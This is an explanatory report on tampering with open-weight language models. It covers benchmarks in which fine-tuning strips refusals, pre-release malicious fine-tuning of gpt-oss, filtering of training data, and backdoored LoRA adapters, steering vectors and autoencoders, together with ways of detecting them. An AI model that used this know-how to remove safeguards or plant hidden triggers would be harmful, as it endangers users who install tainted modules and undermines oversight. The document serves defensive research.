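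None of these experiments used a small module to give a chatbot extremist or hostile values and then measured the effect on its users. The case for that danger combines separate, well-supported findings that small modules can change what a model writes and that what a chatbot writes can change what people believe. But the largest changes in belief came from conversations in which the chatbot argued openly for a position, which a model with a harmful disposition might do only occasionally.

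## Stress tests of open models and of defences built in before release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't stop anyone from adding a harmful module. It can release the model in stages, and model-sharing sites can check modules afterwards. But users can switch off any separate safety filter, so the only safeguards they can't simply leave out are those built into the weights. Researchers test how long these safeguards last by tampering with models and measuring how much of their safety remains.

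### Twenty-one models under nine kinds of tampering

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

The team used nine kinds of tampering. Two were fine-tuning on harmless data, once on the full weights and once with a LoRA adapter, to imitate a company that customises a model with no bad intent. Another two used the same fine-tuning methods with harmful data, and one used harmful data in other languages. Three more combined harmful fine-tuning with techniques from jailbreak prompts. The last disturbed the model's internal representations while it ran, without changing the weights.

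For each model and attack pair, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings, and the researchers kept the most harmful result. The scores therefore estimate what a persistent attacker could achieve. The figures for harmless fine-tuning also come from the worst of 40 attempts, so they probably overstate the damage a typical company would do by accident.

A judge scored each reply to a harmful request on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

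These scores combine a model's willingness to answer with the quality of its answers, so they are not attack success rates. After tampering, the safety-trained Llama models tended to score higher than the versions with only pre-training. The two groups refused about equally often, but the safety-trained models wrote better answers.

In TamperBench, fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter on harmful data produced an average score of 0.81, against 0.82 for fine-tuning all the weights, so an adapter can remove refusals about as well as full fine-tuning. The most effective attack, one of three adapted from jailbreaks, averaged 0.84. The attack on internal representations had a milder effect on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. TamperBench tested only one such attack, so it is better evidence about adapters than about steering vectors.

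### Why the test limits lost ability

Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

$u_{\text{after}} \geq 0.9\,u_{\text{before}}$

Qwen3-8B scored 59 percent before tampering, so an attack had to leave it with at least 53.1 percent. Without this limit, the most harmful version that full fine-tuning produced scored only 18 percent. Such a model's instructions for doing something dangerous are likely to be wrong, even though it will agree to almost anything and its harmfulness score alone would make it look like a serious threat.

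The limit also ensures that a defence gets credit if it works by making tampering ruin the model. Harmfulness scores rose further when Hossain and colleagues raised the limit from a 10 percent loss to 20 percent, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models.

How much the limit on capability damage matters depends on the harm. A model has to give correct answers to help someone build a weapon, but it can produce racist abuse even if its other abilities are damaged. A test for harmful dispositions that discards every damaged model could therefore miss some that are still dangerous.

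### Hardened models

The five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B came from the researchers who had invented the defences. Some of these methods imitate attacks during training, so that the model learns to stay safe under them. Another, called circuit breaking, trains adapters to change how the model processes harmful text. If $h$ is the model's original activation on such text and $h'$ the new one, training aims for

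$h' \cdot h = 0$

so that the new activation has no component along the old one. The hope is that this scrambles whatever the model would have used to write a harmful answer.

Three of the five defences made no real difference after tampering. A fourth, CRL, which extends circuit breaking, helped against harmless fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Under malicious attacks, both averaged 0.85.

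The fifth, TAR, did better, with a worst score of 0.76 instead of 0.88. But even before it was attacked, the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. Roughly 8 points of that loss came from not answering in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. Few people would choose a model that had lost so much ability.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences and applied each to three models. Two cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46 percent to 7–9 percent, yet malicious attacks still raised those models' average harmfulness to at least 0.70. On Qwen3-8B and the safety-trained Llama model, four other defences left harmfulness within 0.04 of its level with no defence.

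A smaller follow-up found no sign that larger models were safer. After harmful LoRA training, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. Some of the increase may reflect better writing rather than weaker safeguards, since both raise the score. The follow-up tested only two large models, with one or two attacks on each, so it can't establish that vulnerability grows with size.

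### OpenAI's attack on its own model

TamperBench measures whether a model will answer harmful requests. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI also tested how much dangerous skill an attacker could add to it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an expert attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then attacked the model as such an attacker would, using OpenAI's own training tools.

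Further training that rewarded the model for complying with requests easily brought its refusal rate on unsafe ones close to zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, the researchers trained the model on specialist data and taught it to use web search better. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, both because it had stopped refusing and because it had become more skilled. The released model scored zero on one set of long questions about biological threats because it always refused, while the altered model outscored human experts. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

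Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level for biology, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web search.

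In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved little. The model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the model's failures had little to do with hacking. For example, it managed its time badly or gave up too soon on promising approaches.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the danger from existing open-weight models, and this contributed to its decision to release it. The researchers did not give the rival models the same malicious training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But they may have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because their specialist datasets were fairly small, their agent software was simple, and they did not try adding back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered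 out of the original training data.

Wallace and colleagues also point out that judging each release against the models already available can miss how risk builds up, because a series of releases could each add only a little risk and together make open-weight models very dangerous. Open-weight models have also improved a great deal since August 2025, so the cybersecurity results in particular are a poor guide to current models.

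According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with malicious fine-tuning before release. The tests covered only capabilities and were not designed to measure how easily someone could make gpt-oss deceptive or hostile.

### Thousands of training steps, or a few hundred

Researchers often measure tamper resistance by the number of training steps a defence survives. A step is one small update to the model's weights after it processes a batch of examples. Developers often report that their defences survive thousands or even tens of thousands of steps, but *Open Technical Problems* puts the best result in tests by outsiders at only several hundred.

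The way these defences work explains part of the gap. In simplified form, a method that imitates attacks during training looks for weights $\theta$ that make this total as small as possible:

$L(\theta) + \lambda \cdot \text{average over } a \text{ of } H(a(\theta))$

Here $L$ measures how badly the model does its ordinary work, $a(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $a$, $H$ measures how harmful the attacked model is, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that harm. The average covers only the attacks the researchers chose to simulate, so the formula does not reward the model for resisting longer attacks or attacks of a different kind, which an outside tester could use.

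Hossain and colleagues found that defences can look effective against a weak attack and still fail against a stronger one. They designed a weak attack, with few steps and mostly harmless data, and tuned two defences against it. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, neither defence kept any of the three models below 0.82.

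Training after pre-training also seems to leave most of a model's knowledge in place. Jain and colleagues concluded in 2023 that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" around what the model can already do, and that further fine-tuning quickly restores the hidden ability. The International AI Safety Report describes the same weakness in unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous material. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning.

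Resistance to many steps may also offer less protection than it appears to. An attacker who can run a hundred steps already has the computer, software and skill, so running several thousand requires little more. *Open Technical Problems* suggests that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

If later training can't reliably remove knowledge, a developer can try to keep the model from acquiring it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text related to biological weapons.

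The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms from a list and let it through if it contained fewer than two. This cleared more than 90 percent of documents using very little computing. The second stage used a small language model to select which of the remaining documents to remove. Together, the two stages added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every suspicious document, which came to 8.42 percent of the main training data and 9.36 percent of the data for a shorter final phase. Much of this was harmless biology. A less strict version applied both stages to the final-phase data and removed 4.96 percent of those documents.

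To measure the result, O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original test, though guessing among the four options should score only 25 percent. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives.

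On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking lowered the scores further. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering against tampering by training the models on biology text for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted, and they held out more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after pre-training. Half of the attack runs used LoRA, so the result is direct evidence that an adapter can't easily restore missing knowledge. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

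Even so, this attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting good data would be the greater obstacle. The biology documents and questions they used, together with companion sets on other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material could be harder to collect. They add that nobody knows how good the data would have to be.

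The defence failed when the models didn't need to remember the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A user, or a model with a search tool, could find such passages. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passages, but no defence the researchers tried withstood the passages combined with fine-tuning.

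O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping this would make the models harder to retrain than filtering alone would. It gave no convincing benefit, and the filtered models' scores often went up. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

The main result also needs some caution because the models were small and had no chat training, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out an experiment. The filter's list of suspicious terms came from the same collection of documents that the researchers later used in the attack, so the filter fitted the attack unusually well.

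### Partial cuts

OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology text out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology-related sources. To test whether the halving worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After they removed refusals from both models, the models did about equally well on biology tests.

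Some simple arithmetic suggests why a partial cut might do so little. Suppose a fact appears in five documents and a filter removes each document with probability $q$. The chance that all five disappear is

$q^5$

A filter that catches half of the documents removes the fact completely about 3 percent of the time, while one that catches 99 percent does so about 95 percent of the time. Real models may need to see a fact several times before they learn it, which would make partial filtering more useful than these figures imply, but a filter still has to be thorough to keep a model from learning the fact.

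In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried a partial cut of training material on a much larger model, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version 81 percent.

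The cuts lowered the model's score on the test from 90.5 to 81 percent, which doubled its failure rate but left it very capable at hacking. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3 percent, so the new training added far more skill than the cuts removed. An open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent, so an attacker could get slightly better results by downloading that instead.

This removal of training material also differed from O'Brien and colleagues'. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 with much more training after pre-training. Leaving material out at that stage can't erase what K3 had already learned. If the missing skill is mostly a matter of practice, an attacker might restore much of it with further training on hacking exercises.

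The jump from 33.3 to 81 percent in Moonshot's results also suggests that a developer with enough computing power and a wide range of tasks can add a great deal of skill after pre-training. Dangerous skills may therefore not always be hard to add, even though OpenAI's extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. A person with a small adapter and one graphics card has far fewer resources than such a developer.

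Reducing a model's hacking skills matters more if its other safeguards are weak. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to the technology news site TechInformed. But reducing these skills can also weaken a model's ability to defend software, because attack and defence require much of the same knowledge.

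### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering training data seems to work much less well on a model's propensities than on its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments in which Maini and colleagues and, separately, Li and colleagues filtered out toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack through prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested Maini and colleagues' models further and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. A few examples in the prompt could also bring out bad behaviour.

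Maini's and Li's teams suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. For example, a model that has never read an insult may not recognise one. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to propensities but not to technical knowledge. A model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without any specific knowledge, whereas laboratory techniques are precise and only a small share of documents describe them.

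*Open Technical Problems* similarly reports that filtering training data appears to withstand tampering when it removes whole fields of science or engineering, but not when it removes niche scientific topics or simpler propensities such as toxicity.

The number of documents that contain a topic can't by itself explain the finding about niche topics, because a niche topic appears in few documents and so should be the easiest to remove. A better explanation may be how much an attacker has to teach the model afterwards. A model that knows virology but has missed one narrow topic needs only a few new facts, some of which it can work out from what it already knows, while a model that has missed the whole field has to be taught the field. For a propensity such as rudeness, the model already has the vocabulary and grammar, so an attacker only has to make it use them.

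No experiment has tested this explanation directly. The toxicity studies and the biology study used different models, filters and attacks, so some of the contrast could come from those differences. A fair comparison would require training models of the same size, removing knowledge of a technical field from some and a propensity from others, and then attacking both groups with the same amount of data.

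### Harmful dispositions need no rare knowledge

Filtering training data is unlikely to prevent a harmful disposition, because a disposition is a propensity rather than a fact found in a few documents. Extremist and deceitful language appears in novels, history books, court reports, news articles and propaganda. As calculated earlier, a filter that catches 99 percent of the documents it targets will usually remove a fact found in only five. If 1,000 documents show people deceiving one another, the same filter leaves about ten, and a real training set contains vastly more than 1,000 such documents. A filter strict enough to remove them all would also remove much of what a model needs to recognise a fraud or discuss a war.

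Models also seem to learn these traits early. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a usable steering vector for malice near the start of pre-training. They used a model trained on ordinary data, so they did not test the effect of filtering that data. Still, the result suggests that a developer can't expect a model to learn language well without also learning about malice.

The cost of data gives little protection against attempts to push a model toward harmful values, though O'Brien and colleagues see it as the main barrier to restoring dangerous knowledge. Graham and colleagues shifted a model's politics with 50 answers about workplace policy. An attacker who wants a model to express contempt for some group doesn't need an expert such as a biologist to write the examples, and may be able to use a steering vector that requires no training.

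Developers could instead try to remove a concept such as violence or abuse from the model's internal representations after the model has learned it. The International AI Safety Report says this can help against some misuse, but people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often reverse the removal.

Filtering can still limit what a model with a harmful disposition can do. If someone makes a filtered model willing to help with biological weapons, it can provide little information about them from memory. Filtering doesn't limit its ability to help with harassment, fraud or political manipulation, because these depend on ordinary language skills that no developer would want to remove.

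Current stress tests don't measure how easily a model acquires a harmful disposition. TamperBench scores replies to harmful requests, and both that score and the attack success rate can miss such a disposition entirely. Researchers could build a better test mostly from existing parts, by combining TamperBench's search over attacks with the questions about deception, discrimination and dangerous advice that Domingues and colleagues used. This test would show how little training it takes to make a model hostile or dishonest, and whether any defence raises that amount.

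## Tainted modules and how well inspection finds them

The victim of a tainted module is the person who installs it, unlike in the stress tests, where the person who alters the model wants the harmful result. For example, someone might download an adapter that answers medical questions well but also has a behaviour that its maker added and the description doesn't mention.

### Why shared modules get little checking

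Well-known companies release most of the large models that people build on, but individual developers make and share most of the adapters. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, point out that no authority certifies adapters and that users can do little to check who made one. They examined 311 adapters and found that the makers of 276, about 89 percent, had not fully published their training data. To find out what such an adapter has learned, a user has to examine the file or test how the adapter behaves.

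Most people only test an adapter on its advertised task. A backdoored adapter passes that test because its maker wants people to keep using it.

People also share steering vectors, along with the pairs of example texts used to calculate them, though on a smaller scale. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) notes that popular software for running models can load a downloaded vector directly. A user can recalculate the vector from the texts, but this only confirms the arithmetic. If someone has tampered with the texts, the recalculated vector will be just as harmful.

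### What tainted modules have done in tests

Chen and colleagues made backdoored versions of six public adapters. The medical one recommended a particular company's product whenever a question involved a basketball player. Another, meant to mask personal details in text, left them in when the trigger appeared. In the stealthiest versions, the backdoors worked on 67 to 94 percent of triggered inputs, and the adapters still did their advertised jobs about as well as the originals. The backdoors also activated on 7 to 35 percent of inputs that lacked the full trigger, so a tester has some chance of finding them by accident.

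*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes a tainted adapter that screened messages for attempts to hijack an AI system. When the trigger was placed in front of the malicious messages in the test, the adapter let all of them through. Without the trigger, it classified 95.7 percent of messages correctly, the same score as a clean adapter.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tampered with the example texts used to make steering vectors for simple habits, such as answering in Spanish or in lowercase. Two open-weight models steered with the tainted vectors answered 20 to 55 percent of harmful requests. With clean vectors, made from the original texts, the models answered under 11 percent in seven of the eight cases and 25 percent in the other. In those seven cases, the tainted vector also produced the advertised habit about as reliably as the clean one.

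Even a tool for studying models can carry a backdoor. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into features people can interpret, then rebuilds the activations from those features. In some uses the rebuilt activations replace the originals, so the autoencoder acts as a steering module. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, altered autoencoders for three open-weight models so that the models added an unrequested line, harmless and easy to count, to programs they wrote. Some versions did this only when the prompt contained a cue. For any given activation, the altered autoencoder reported the same features as the original, so a user who inspected only the features would find nothing wrong.

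### Behavioural probing

The most direct check is to run the module and try to set off the backdoor. Lelle's version starts with messages that the screening adapter ought to reject. The tester puts each of 21 phrases in front of every message and records the share that the adapter wrongly lets through, $r_p$ for phrase $p$. Two numbers summarise the results. One is the average of $r_p$ over all the phrases, and the other is the gap between the worst phrase and that average:

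$\text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \text{average of } r_p$

A clean adapter let through at most 2 percent of messages for any phrase. With a weak backdoor, the adapter let through 53 percent for the worst phrase and 9 percent on average. A strong backdoor also raised the average to about 30 percent, because phrases similar to the trigger activated it too.

Lelle tried this on 30 backdoored and 4 clean adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a very small model. When the list contained phrases similar to the trigger, Lelle could identify all 30 backdoors from either number, even if the trigger itself was missing from the list. With no similar phrases, Lelle could identify 25 from the gap and 26 from the average. The missed backdoors all worked only some of the time. The same thresholds also correctly classified all eleven adapters in a small trial on two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 1B.

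Lelle reports no false alarms among the four clean adapters, but the thresholds were set just high enough not to flag them, so this result was guaranteed. In a later experiment with a longer list of phrases, a clean adapter had a gap of 0.031, above the earlier threshold of 0.025.

Much of the test failed when Lelle trained three adapters with a longer trigger made mostly of common words, then probed them with phrases unlike it. The gap did not distinguish these adapters from a clean one. The average flagged two of the three, and the third was right on the threshold. A tester also can't easily guess which phrases count as similar to the trigger. Given the same trigger, Qwen 2.5 1.5B came to respond to a rare technical term in it, while Llama 3.2 1B responded to the common word at the start.

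The tester also has to know what a bad answer looks like. This is obvious for a screening tool, because an attacker wants it to let malicious messages through. But someone testing the medical adapter would have to think of both basketball and product recommendations.

Reading incoming messages for suspicious phrases isn't a reliable substitute. Chen and colleagues asked 34 people to pick the triggered text out of five. The participants found a clumsy trigger 97 percent of the time, but only 44 percent of the time after the researchers reworded it. They did worse than guessing when the trigger was a topic.

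### Reading an adapter's weights

Another approach is to inspect the adapter file without running the model. Any adapter's contribution to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces:

$BA = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$

Each piece responds to one direction in the incoming activations, $v_i$, and pushes the output along another, $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the piece's strength. A rank-8 adapter has at most eight pieces per matrix, and the list of their strengths is called the spectrum.

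Lelle used a simple statistic, which measures how much the overall size of $BA$ varies from one matrix to the next. It separated all 30 backdoored adapters from the 4 clean ones on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, including those that probing had missed, and computing it took less than a second per adapter. But the lowest backdoored value was about 1 percent above the highest clean one.

The statistic mostly failed on Qwen 2.5 7B. The chance that a backdoored adapter scored higher than a clean one, a measure called AUC, fell from 1 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Training's random starting point affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. The statistic was also near chance on Llama 3.2 1B, although a related one separated three backdoored adapters from three clean ones. The thresholds also depended on the adapter's rank. Lelle's rank-16 threshold flagged none of the rank-8 adapters and all of the rank-32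 adapters, including the clean ones.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, comes closest to testing for harm that needs no trigger. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, some ordinary and others trained to favour harmful or unhelpful answers. A simple classifier used the adapters' spectra and the directions of their pieces to tell the two kinds apart, and it correctly classified all 11 adapters held back for testing. Models with the adapters trained toward harm complied with 26.6 percent of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2 percent for models with the ordinary ones.

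The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the ordinary adapters came from one training method and none of the bad ones did. The classifier may have learned to recognise the method. Paul could have tested this with good adapters made by the same method as the harmful ones, but did not include any. The classifier also perfectly separated the harmful adapters from the unhelpful ones. This is better evidence because both groups came from the same method, but the test used only five adapters.

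Paul then tested a classifier on adapters built a third way, from steering vectors. It rated every one healthier than every adapter of the kind it had learned to flag, an AUC of 0. The steering-vector adapters made the model produce gibberish, so the result may exaggerate the problem. Still, a scanner trained on adapters made with one method can't be trusted to recognise those made with another.

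PEFTGuard, an existing scanner that reads adapter weights, detected none of Chen and colleagues' backdoored adapters. LLMScan, which examines the model's internal activity as it runs, did better. On the stealthiest versions, its accuracy was 71 and 79 percent for two of the adapters, but only 59 percent for a general chatbot and 49 percent for the medical adapter.

### Comparing tuned weights with the originals

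Someone who has both the tuned model and the original can subtract one set of weights from the other, even if the maker has merged an adapter into the model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) break the difference into pieces as above and keep the output directions of the strongest ones. While the model runs, they measure how closely its activations line up with each direction and record the highest and lowest values so far. They flag any message that produces a value outside the recorded range.

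False alarms become rarer as the monitor sees more ordinary messages. If messages arrive in random order, the chance that the $n$th one sets a new high or low in a particular direction is at most $2/n$. For $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about

$\frac{2t}{n}$

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions in their set-up, so the bound falls to 1 percent after 256,000 messages.

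Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger, five of them with adapters. In eight of the nine, the monitor flagged 93 to 100 percent of triggered conversations by the end of the model's reply, with false alarms on less than 1 percent of ordinary ones. In the ninth, which used an adapter, it flagged 27 percent of triggered prompts before the model replied and 67 percent of conversations by the end. Zhong and Raghunathan think the trigger's words were too common in the ordinary messages, which would have widened the range the monitor treated as normal. They report a much better result with other trigger words.

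The monitor works on a model already in use and can stop a reply the first time someone uses the trigger. It is much less useful as a check before installation. To check models this way, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million stored conversations through each of three commercial models and looked at the ones with the most extreme values. They found, for example, that Qwen 2.5 7B is especially prone to using emoji. But this kind of audit can't find a backdoor if its trigger doesn't appear in the stored conversations.

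### Neutralising a suspect adapter

A user could also try to repair an adapter without knowing whether it is tainted. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, find the refusal direction in the original model and again with the adapter attached. While the adapted model runs, they add

$h' = h + m_1 b + m_2 o$

where $b$ is the original refusal direction and $o$ is the part of the new one that lies at right angles to it. This pushes the model back toward refusing harmful requests, and the user doesn't need to know the trigger. On one model, building the patch took about 15 seconds.

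They tested it on three models with five kinds of backdoor, using adapters for school mathematics and then for common-sense questions. The table gives the average percentage of triggered harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | Mathematics: before | After | Common sense: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8 | 39.0 | 73.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7 | 40.2 | 75.4 | 60.4 |
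| Mistral-7B | 78.2 | 50.1 | 78.6 | 71.1 |

The patch did much better than three older repair methods, which hardly changed the success rate. It lowered accuracy by about two percentage points in mathematics and by almost nothing on the common-sense questions. But even in the best case, 39 percent of triggered requests still succeeded, and on Mistral the patch barely helped with the second task. On Llama-3-8B, it cut the success rate by an average of 56 percent, but by only 22 percent against backdoors trained to withstand it.

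The patch is likely to help only when the backdoor works by suppressing refusals. It has no obvious way to stop a medical adapter from recommending one company's product, because the model wouldn't have refused the question even without the backdoor.

### Checking and repairing steering vectors

Tainted steering vectors seem easier to fix, at least when the attacker is trying to weaken refusals. Reading the example texts doesn't help much. When Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked a leading AI model to look for harmful or tampered entries, it flagged only 17 of 960 texts from the tainted sets. It flagged all 128 openly harmful prompts in a control test and none of the clean texts.

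Measuring the vector itself worked far better. The clean vectors were almost at right angles to the refusal direction, with cosine similarities within 0.10 of zero, while the tainted ones pointed partly against it, with similarities of -0.22 to -0.59. When Aidakhmetov and colleagues subtracted each tainted vector's component along the refusal direction, they removed on average about 82 percent of the increase in harmful answers and left the advertised habit nearly intact. An attacker could try to avoid detection by keeping the overlap small, but in the one case the researchers tested, limiting it to 0.10 left only 3 percent of the increase in harmful answers.

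The same subtraction helped much less when Li and colleagues applied it to clean vectors with accidental side effects, probably because the tampering targeted this one direction, while the accidental damage also came from elsewhere. Similarly, a vector tainted to make a model dishonest might pass the refusal check. Aidakhmetov and colleagues did not test vectors tainted for other purposes.

### Harmful dispositions that are always on

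A harmful disposition that is always on should be easier to find than a backdoor because the tester doesn't need a secret phrase, but they still have to ask about the right subject. The standard eight questions missed a rise in discrimination in Domingues and colleagues' adapters, and a test of the advertised task would miss even more.

The specialised checks are a poor fit for this problem. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor learns what is normal from the tuned model itself, so a disposition that affects every reply counts as normal. Huo and colleagues' patch strengthens refusals, but models with emergent misalignment typically still refuse openly harmful requests. Searching the adapter file for a known misaligned direction could also fail, because Ed and Anna's misaligned adapter hardly resembled the direction that removed its misalignment.

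Paul's classifier detected harm without a trigger, though only for adapters that Paul had made in a known way. It also gave high scores to the adapters trained to be unhelpful, which complied with harmful requests only slightly more often than ordinary adapters did. A high score is therefore a reason to test an adapter further, but weak evidence that it is dangerous.

Zhong and Raghunathan's audit might expose a strong slant. In Qwen 2.5 7B, they found directions linked to Chinese political essays, and the model's answers on Taiwan follow the Chinese government's position. But they found no political directions in the OLMo model, even though 1.7 to 3.7 percent of the training examples they sampled were political.

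Monitoring with persona vectors would be a more direct test, but none of these studies tried it on shared adapters.

### Checking a whole public site

Sites such as Hugging Face, where people share models and adapters, host so many adapters that even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate would flag many clean ones. Suppose a site has 100,000 adapters and 100 of them are tainted. A scanner that catches 85 percent of tainted adapters and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones would find 85 of the 100 but also flag 999 clean adapters. Reviewers would have to examine about thirteen flagged adapters for each tainted one they found.

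Lelle's experiments can't show that the false-alarm rate is as low as 1 percent. Showing that with 95 percent confidence would require scanning about 300 clean adapters without a false alarm, and Lelle's main test included only four clean adapters.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle for some checks. At one second each, Lelle's weight statistic could cover 100,000 adapters in about 28 hours. But it would need clean examples for every base model and rank, and it might still fail, as it did on Qwen 2.5 7B. Probing seems to transfer better between models, but Lelle's set-up required 1,260 answers per adapter, and someone has to write a suitable test for each kind of job. A site could more realistically use a fast weight check to decide which adapters to probe first.

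### What a careful user can do

A user can avoid much of the risk by choosing an adapter whose maker has published the training data. Other people can then examine the data, though they may miss tampered examples that look ordinary. Downloading the adapter as a separate file instead of a merged model also helps, because the user can run the same prompts with and without it.

Tests should cover more than the advertised task. Aidakhmetov and colleagues recommend trying a shared steering vector on harmful requests as well as the harmless ones it was made for, and the same advice makes sense for adapters. A user can also ask ordinary questions on unrelated subjects, then repeat the advertised task with many different phrases in the prompt. If the module changes answers unrelated to its purpose, that is a good reason to reject it. For a steering vector, the user should also measure its overlap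 with the refusal direction, subtract that overlap and run the tests again.

A module can pass all of these tests and still respond to a trigger that the user never tried. If that would be serious, as in screening messages for attacks or giving medical advice, users are safer training an adapter on data they have collected and checked. Training can be quick, since Graham and colleagues' adapters took only about five minutes each.

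## What surveys of model-sharing sites and documented cases show

Hugging Face shows the name, tags, description and usually the download count of each public model, so researchers can survey altered models without running them. They mostly can't see what people do with those models on their own computers, so there is good evidence that models with their safeguards removed are plentiful and easy to get, but much less evidence about the harm they cause. Most of what is known about harm comes from individual cases, and in some of them the user's instructions seem to have mattered more than the change to the model.

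### How the surveys counted

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for repositories (pages that hold a model's files) whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" or "roleplay", and kept only those for models that generate text. The matching repositories came from 1,303 accounts and made up less than half a percent of the more than two million models on the site.

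A keyword search misses models whose makers don't advertise what they did. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 17,104 models and linked each to the models and datasets it came from. They trained a classifier on 1,218 models known to be uncensored and the same number that had gone through safety training. The classifier sorted models by these links, so a model built from an uncensored model, or trained on harmful text, probably counted as uncensored too.

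The classifier matched human labels about 99 percent of the time. But people had based those labels mostly on the makers' own descriptions, which the classifier also used, so the score is weak evidence of how the models behave. Lin and colleagues also ran 84 models from the uncensored group and confirmed that all of them lacked safeguards.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separated original stripped models from compressed copies, which store the same weights less precisely so that a model fits on an ordinary computer. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 search results, and nobody checked a sample of its decisions by hand. GPT-5 rejected 30 percent of the results as irrelevant and found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, along with some blended models and harmful datasets.

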